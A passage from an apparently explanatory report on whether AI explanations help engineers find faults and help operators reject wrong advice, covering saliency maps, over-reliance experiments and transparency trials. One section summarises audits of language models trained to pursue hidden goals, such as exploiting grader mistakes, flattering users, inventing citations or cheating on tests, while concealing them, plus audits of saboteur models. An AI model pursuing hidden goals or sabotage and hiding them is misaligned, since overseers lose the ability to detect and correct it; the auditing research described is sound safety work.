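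*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown spurious signals. Both views could be right if explanations contain traces of a fault that people don't notice, as the aeroplane heatmaps did. In that case, engineers should use software to screen thousands of heatmaps first, then examine only the unusual groups it finds.

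### The peak at age 38

Reviewers who build models for a living might find more faults than other reviewers. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems they meet at work. They then built examples of those problems into a dataset and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists at a large technology company examined the model. Six examined an additive version with its curves, and five examined a black-box version with SHAP scores.

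The eleven participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Most of the successes came on two problems that participants could spot with little help from the tools. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults hidden in the data.

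| Fault in the data | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same information entered as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, or a quarter. The first fault should have been the easiest to see. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predicted income jumped at exactly that age. One participant noticed the jump, couldn't account for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their own understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

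Eleven people is a small sample, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment and were no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of all participants gave a favourable deployment rating. For each chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant.

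People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. However, they were no less willing to deploy. Participants with more years of machine learning experience were more cautious, as were those who read the charts more accurately, so training reviewers may help as much as improving the charts. The survey is a limited guide to safety work because its participants couldn't explore the data themselves and had nothing at stake if the model failed.

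A bad explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who had studied uninformative explanations became worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

### How much a clean review is worth

Given these results, explanations are more useful for investigating a suspected fault than for showing that a system has no faults.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 runway detectors rely on a cue their developers haven't thought of. Suppose also that reviewers with saliency maps catch a quarter of these faulty detectors, about the rate at which the data scientists in Kaur's study found hidden faults, and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

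| | Reviewers report a problem | Reviewers report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 faulty detectors | 50 | 150 |
| 800 sound detectors | 40 | 760 |

When the reviewers report a problem, the chance that the detector is faulty rises from 20% to 56% (50 in 90). When they report nothing, it falls only to 16% (150 in 910), so the developer learns very little from a clean review. If the reviewers caught 95% of the faults instead, a clean review would reduce the chance to 1.3% (10 in 770).

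Engineers can also check a reported problem by erasing the suspected cue and seeing what changes, whereas a review that finds no problems leaves them nothing further to test.

A review that finds no faults is therefore weak evidence that a model has no unintended behaviours, a claim EASA wants explanations to support. To strengthen that evidence, the developer would have to report how often the same reviewers, using the same maps, notice a fault when there is one. The developer could more easily defend a narrower claim by listing the cues that engineers have tested directly, which an assessor can check and ask to extend.

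The developer can estimate how often reviewers find faults by planting faults in some networks, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and not telling the reviewers which networks have them. Researchers who study language models now do this regularly.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the automatic grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

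The successful teams could examine the network's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activity into many features. Researchers try to label each feature with the idea that seems to trigger it. The teams could also search the training documents and try to expose the fault by provoking the model. Because there were only four teams and several tools were in use at once, the exercise can't show how much each tool contributed.

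People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Internal inspection and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Access to training data also matters for assessors of aircraft and cars, because a supplier may be willing to hand over a finished network but not the images used to train it. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game that it used to test them, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other games.

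Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a wider range of faults. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

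With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. It used another language model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued. Tools for inspecting or altering the network's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

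Internal inspection can fail even when it reveals the right evidence. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The features clearly concerned the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Like the data scientists who saw the jump at age 38, it had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion.

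Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined models that might be sabotaging the company. They identified all three saboteurs, which had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and did not flag either of two harmless models. A runway detector doesn't conceal anything on purpose either, but auditors can't question it, and its fault may appear only in weather in which nobody has tested it.

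### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal inspection on mistakes and oddities that language models produce without being trained to. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two parameters had misled it. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

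The team collected 1,294 proposed edits of this kind for Gemma. Some had changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and the others by no more than 15. The team asked an AI agent to predict whether each edit would have a large effect. The agent either saw only the conversation or could also use one of three tools that read the network's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activity in words.

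None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers varied the settings, tried agents from three companies and had another model spend a night optimising the instructions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the edits that mattered had a description that explicitly connected the two.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that find planted faults fail here. Training a model to have a secret leaves traces unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In a natural fault, the cause is an ordinary part of the input. The network would have represented the parameter names whether or not they caused the mistake. The same applies to approach lights in a picture of a runway.

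Supporters of explanation tools often say that the tools' real use is to suggest ideas for engineers to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had supplied the idea, and gave two older language models only a description of the odd behaviour. For every case, each model guessed the published cause within its first three tries at least 60% of the time. Four cases are not many, and the tools may be more useful for faults that are harder to guess. The experiment also ruled out altering the network's internal activity, which engineers would be free to do.

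Editing the input and counting the results did work. The researchers' software looked for odd behaviour in a large number of outputs, proposed causes and tested each with 10 to 15 edits, at about $1.90 per investigation. The makers of a runway detector could investigate its 20 misses the same way, but this would only explain failures that have already shown up in testing.

Engineers would have to understand the whole network to rule out the remaining faults by inspection, and specialists have become less hopeful that this is possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to understand its models completely, in favour of work that it can check against practical tasks.

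For now, planting faults is the best way to measure how well a review finds faults, provided that developers treat the result as an upper limit. Reviewers who find nine out of ten planted faults will probably find a smaller share of accidental ones, so the safety case should assume a lower detection rate for those.

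## Do explanations help people rely on AI only when it is right?

Some faults get past every review and reach users. Operators can't repair a network, but they can reject a wrong output if they recognise that it is wrong. Designers often add explanations to help them recognise wrong outputs. To test whether this works, researchers compare how often people accept right and wrong advice with and without explanations.

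### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude in which someone expects a person or machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

Lee and See consider calibration, which is how well trust matches what the machine can do, and also how finely trust varies. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes as much as the machine's capability does, and high *specificity* if it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose a runway detector is right on 99% of clear approaches and 70% of snowy ones, and one approach in seven is snowy. A pilot who expects it to be right 95% of the time in any weather has the correct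 average but trusts it far too much in snow. Telling the pilot the detector's average accuracy would not help. It is harder to explain each output in a way that makes trust rise and fall with the detector's performance from one approach to the next.

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting how many of the AI's suggestions people accept, and the two measures don't always agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on choosing healthier meals. People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace, but reported trust had no significant link with accepting its right ones. Many studies nevertheless use only questionnaires. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, gives its highest marks for method to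 a study of 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those scores don't show whether the participants could tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical test, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a person accepts or rejects each answer. Because each question has only two possible answers, a person who rejects the AI's answer is correct exactly when the AI is wrong.

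| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 | 92 |

Without an explanation, the person accepts 70 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so 80 final answers are correct. The reassuring explanation persuades the person to accept eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. The total stays at 80, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would report no effect. But over-reliance has risen from 50% to 90%, which matters a great deal if accepting a wrong answer can cause a crash and rejecting a right one only causes a delay.

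The overall acceptance rate is no better as a measure, because it is 80% both without an explanation and with the discriminating one, even though that explanation adds 12 correct answers.

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *u* is under-reliance and *o* is over-reliance, the share of correct final answers is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

When the AI is usually right, the first term dominates. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the same reassuring explanation would raise the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 93.1%, even though the person would accept nine in ten of the AI's wrong answers. A purely persuasive explanation can therefore look useful in a trial more easily when the AI is more accurate.

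*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A similar trial of the invented example would include only the 80 right answers, and the reassuring explanation would score higher than the discriminating one, by 78 to 76.

### Highlighted words and confidence scores

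A related problem in early experiments was that the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's advice with explanations were right 74.6% of the time, which was better than people alone (51.1%) but worse than the AI alone (87.0%).

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews in each set and 13 of 20 test questions. Each group that had AI help included about 100 people and saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or, for the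 law test, a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights selected by LIME scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, explaining the AI's preferred answer on the beer reviews and the law test tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern was not visible in the averages. But on the book reviews, people were about 5% more accurate on the AI's errors when they saw the highlights. Most of those errors were easy to recognise, and the researchers suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less.

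Confidence was hard to improve on because it already showed where most of the errors were. In each set of reviews, the 25 answers with the lowest confidence included seven of the AI's eight errors. The team then tried an adaptive display that also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing with it indiscriminately would introduce more errors than it corrected.

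*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured reliance more directly. Its 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Each participant made a prediction, saw information from the AI and then chose whether to switch to the AI's prediction. Those who saw a confidence score switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. Without the score, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved trust calibration.

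However, accuracy did not improve. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and people were less accurate than the AI even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. A participant who correctly distrusted the AI on a hard case had no better answer to use instead. This limits how much any explanation can help an operator. A pilot who knows that a runway detector is unreliable in fog gains little from rejecting its detection if the runway isn't visible from the cockpit either, unless the pilot can go around.

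Zhang and colleagues then showed another group SHAP scores instead of confidence scores. These participants switched no more selectively than people who saw neither, and their accuracy did not improve. With only nine people in the group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Making people think before they see the advice

People may accept wrong advice because they never examine the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tried to prevent this. They showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it, each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared the possible replacements by carbohydrate and flavour.

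Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Having to think first reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who had to think first got about 67% of the meals right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. They accepted bad advice less often, and probably good advice less often too.

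Because the task had more than two options, people could reject the AI's wrong ingredient and still choose another wrong one, and in both groups they did so in about a quarter of cases. Even the people who had to think first did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Participants found the system simpler when the advice appeared immediately. Those who trusted and liked a display more did worse when the AI was wrong. A manufacturer that chose a cockpit display by asking pilots which they preferred could therefore pick the more dangerous one, and EASA's guidance on using detail to build trust contains no warning against this.

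### Clinicians and a biased model

The meal experiment used paid online workers, who needed no special training and could lose at most a small bonus. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

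The first two cases came without AI, and clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly, as Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports. Six later cases came with AI predictions, and in three of these the researchers used a model that they had deliberately biased. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from the starting level:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
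| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations made people more gullible in the beer review task, but there is no sign that they had that effect on the clinicians.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that made the model's fault visible by openly highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted in a diagnosis of pneumonia had good reason to ignore the model, but most apparently didn't realise this. Showing clinicians a bad reason helps only if they recognise it as bad, and they still have to make the diagnosis themselves.

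The medical imaging review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with both the predictions and saliency maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% when the maps were added. The maps' additional gain was about seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant.

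One useful control is to give clinicians deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions without telling them. If clinicians are as accurate and confident with a false explanation as with a real one, the content of the real explanation can't be what helps them.

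### What the pooled results show

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments with different tasks, participants and AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as a pilot or doctor does with an AI's advice. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either on average. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well the combinations did.

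The average effect could be near zero because some explanations help people tell when the AI is right, while others reassure them whether or not it is. The next step is to find out how the two kinds differ.

### Cheaper checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will do neither and accept the answer. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

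Researchers tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. For half of the 340 people in the first experiment, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the path. In medium mazes, over-reliance appeared to fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the path clearly reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

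Further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check but kept its content the same. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") describes the same path as the highlighting, but the reader has to trace it square by square. The list did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. They judged about 45 wrong answers between them, so by the rule of three the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%, even if the decisions were independent.

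Higher pay also reduced over-reliance on AI. In a test with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent, so over-reliance is not simply a fixed weakness of human thinking.

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers made sure the explanation exposed every error, which a saliency map may not do.

### Can the person verify the answer?

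Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this result in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare this kind of checking to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a path through a maze may take a long search, but checking a proposed path takes only as long as following it.

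The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader check the AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. The same kind of highlighting doesn't settle the question when the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, because the rest of the review could be negative.

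An explanation can also be able to prove one answer but not its opposite. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs the shortest path to each exit, because a path to only one proves little. For other questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation can verify the answer because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

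Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such an advantage, and in those cases people did as well without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

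The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they may have been more generous to the successes. One of the five successes, a study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had listed it among studies that showed no such advantage and noted that it did not report the AI's own score on the questions used.

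The account fits most of the experiments above. People can't use highlighted words to verify that a beer review is positive, or SHAP scores to verify a stranger's income. They can't confirm pneumonia from a heatmap of an X-ray either, although the heatmap can reveal a bad reason for the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect revealing bad reasons to help only rarely, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a poor one.

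The meal experiment, which is not in their table, is harder to reconcile with their account. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so that ingredient was missing from the list on the screen. Participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but most didn't. When the advice appeared immediately, participants accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time. So an explanation that lets people check the advice isn't enough if they have no reason to start checking.

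Explanations that show similar past cases may be another exception. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people predicted incomes or classified short texts with an AI's help. Only these explanations improved performance on both tasks. On the income task, people were less accurate with saliency scores than with no explanation. A similar case with a known outcome gives a person some evidence that doesn't come from the AI's reasoning, though it doesn't prove the answer. Fok and Weld's account can fit this result because it allows for degrees of verification, but that also makes it harder to refute.

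They also point out that a person who spots an AI's error still has to find the right answer. In their example, an AI is right 10% of the time and two people can tell perfectly when it is. Working alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Both accept only the AI's right answers and work out the rest themselves, but the first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy and the second only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

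For similar reasons, Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes, as the 100-case example does. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right given what the person knows at the time. This standard is fairer for judging an operator, but a safety engineer still needs the outcome measure, because the wrong outputs that people accept are the ones that reach the rest of the system.

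On this account, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. If a highlighted path is a valid route to the exit, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can and can't do. This may matter for a pilot, who uses the same detector on hundreds of approaches.

An enlarged picture of the area inside the runway detector's box, shown next to the runway number from the approach chart, might be more useful than a saliency map. Once the aircraft is close enough for the camera to resolve the painted number, the pilot can compare the two in a second or so. The pilot could then catch a box drawn around a road or the wrong runway. The picture wouldn't help in thick fog, or when the detector misses the runway and draws no box. It also isn't strictly an explanation, because it helps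 the pilot check the output but doesn't show how the network produced it.

### Advice from language models

Language models worsen the problem because they can produce equally fluent arguments for wrong and right answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both findings fit the verification account, since a source gives the reader something to check and a contradiction shows that something is wrong.

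The same review describes a test of three other remedies on 400 people, who answered law-test questions and estimated numbers from images. One group saw a permanent warning about relying on the AI, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some groups also became more confident after poor decisions about whether to rely on the AI.

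An explanation can instead address why the model is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation in a fact-checking task, one that connects the evidence to the model's verdict and one that connects it to the model's uncertainty. Unlike a confidence score alone, an explanation of uncertainty could show a reader which piece of evidence to examine. The adaptive highlights on the beer reviews are a reason for caution, because they also drew attention to doubtful cases but didn't make people significantly more accurate.

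Researchers are also trying language models as substitutes for human participants, since trials with people are slow and expensive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* gave 14 models the tasks from Chen and colleagues' experiments. On the income task, the results for all 14 tended to match the human result, in which similar cases helped most and saliency scores did worst, and the agreement was statistically significant for eight of them. The text task was less informative because the models were already too accurate for explanations to help much. A developer could use such simulations to discard poor displays early, but agreement with non-experts on one task is no evidence of how many wrong boxes a trained pilot would accept.

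## What do trials with controllers, plant operators and ship's officers show?

Explanations could be more useful or less useful to air traffic controllers and reactor operators than to paid volunteers. Training may help an operator recognise a bad reason that a volunteer would accept. But operators also have settled ways of working, so they may dislike advice even when it is safe.

The work also differs from most of the experiments with volunteers and clinicians, in which a person saw one case, decided, and moved on to the next. A ship's officer supervises for hours while doing other things, and has to notice that a decision is needed before making one. Spending ten seconds reading an explanation does little harm in a quiz, but it takes a control room operator's attention off the plant.

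Failures are also much rarer in service than in these trials. Volunteers typically saw wrong advice in about a fifth of cases, a rate no regulator would accept in a landing system. As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively, as Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

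Higher stakes may have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants used an unreliable decision aid to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, and could check its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Real operators have far more to lose, so they might be more careful than volunteers.

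### What human-factors researchers mean by transparency

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, usually speak of transparency rather than explanation. They call automation transparent if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most widely used model of transparency in 2014. It builds on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

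| Level | What the display shows | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and trying to achieve | It is tracking runway 27 for landing |
| 2 | Why | The painted number matches the approach chart |
| 3 | What it expects next, and how sure it is | It will probably lose the runway in cloud within 20 seconds |

None of these messages describes the network's weights or the pixels it responded to. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that computer scientists originally developed explainable AI for developers, not end users. Operators can also check some of these messages themselves. If the detector predicts that it will lose the runway in 20 seconds, the pilot can wait and see whether it does. Level 2 is harder because it requires a learned component's reasons. If a post hoc method supplies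 them, engineers still have to test whether they are faithful.

Designers sometimes want automation that works so smoothly that nobody notices it. Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show the danger. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down when sensor readings indicated too steep a climb, and the crew manual didn't mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they didn't know about. However, Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and showing operators everything would overload them.

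### Unmanned vehicles and an adviser that is often wrong

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested Chen's model with participants who played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

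Performance and reported trust rose with transparency. Response time did not increase, and neither did workload, whether measured by ratings or objectively. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, greater transparency led people to accept more right plans and reject more wrong ones, both in this experiment and in a later one with a similar task. An explanation that merely persuaded people would have led them to accept more right plans but not to reject more wrong ones.

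This is good evidence of better calibration, but the conditions were favourable. People quickly learn to check an agent that is wrong 37.5% of the time. The agent's mistakes also concerned information from outside the agent, so participants who could see what a plan took into account could spot what was missing. A pilot in fog may have no more information than the detector, and so no similar way to spot its mistakes.

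Skraaning and colleagues also note that Mercado and colleagues reported no results on situation awareness and that trust rose only in particular blocks of the data. They found that different experiments put different information at the same level of Chen's model, and they wanted a comparison with a display that had no transparency.

Van de Merwe and colleagues' review covers 17 experiments in safety-critical settings. In six of them, people judged proposals from an automated system. Three of these six found that transparency helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and one found no effect on either. None found a change in workload. One experiment found that transparency slowed responses, two found that it sped them up and one found no difference.

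Only four of the 17 experiments used people trained for the job: one used nuclear operators, one used airline pilots and two used car drivers. The three experiments that found people were better at rejecting wrong proposals all used participants without such training.

Later experiments on unmanned vehicles have tested which part of a transparent display helps. *Deciphering automation transparency* noted that earlier studies had always combined extra information with a recommendation, which might encourage people to stop thinking for themselves. Its experiments therefore presented the information with and without recommendations, and made both inaccurate some of the time. People decided faster and more accurately when they got recommendations, but overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, so this doesn't show that they rejected more of the wrong advice.

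Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied whether operators should choose how much information they see. More transparency helped people decide more accurately when to use the automation, but letting them set the level was no better than a fixed setting. EASA's guidance allows designers to let users set the level of detail, but this result gives no reason to expect that doing so will improve decisions.

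### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews operated a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. This is much closer to real supervision than answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component involved, offered more detailed displays of controllers and programs, and announced some of the activity aloud. Crews using it responded faster to minor and major disturbances, noticed more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and rated the work as less complex.

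Situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the system told crews what equipment had failed but not why. It improved in the second, where spoken messages also gave the reason. This is some evidence for the value of Level 2 information, but the crews rated their own awareness, and the review suggests that such ratings may reflect confidence more than actual awareness. Another experiment in the review used both self-ratings and a method that freezes the simulation to question people about the current situation. Only the answers to the questions showed a benefit from transparency.

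In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Crews monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. In the transparent version, extra displays showed which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. These displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or the crews' ratings of their own performance, but crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked fewer of its readings.

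Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews lacked the capacity to monitor both the agent and the plant, and that the separate displays distracted them from the plant. That seems plausible, but the experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was shown to the crews, so it can't show which change removed the benefit. It does show that accurate information about the automation can make operators worse at noticing what is happening to the system they are responsible for. Workload ratings did not change, so they did not reveal this effect.

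All three experiments measured how well crews ran the plant, but none measured how often crews would accept a wrong recommendation, so they can't show whether transparency reduces over-reliance.

### Ship's officers

Ships that steer themselves may still have a person watching, perhaps from the shore. For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what that person would need to know, then developed displays in workshops with five. The displays added layers of information about how the system had interpreted the traffic and what it planned to do.

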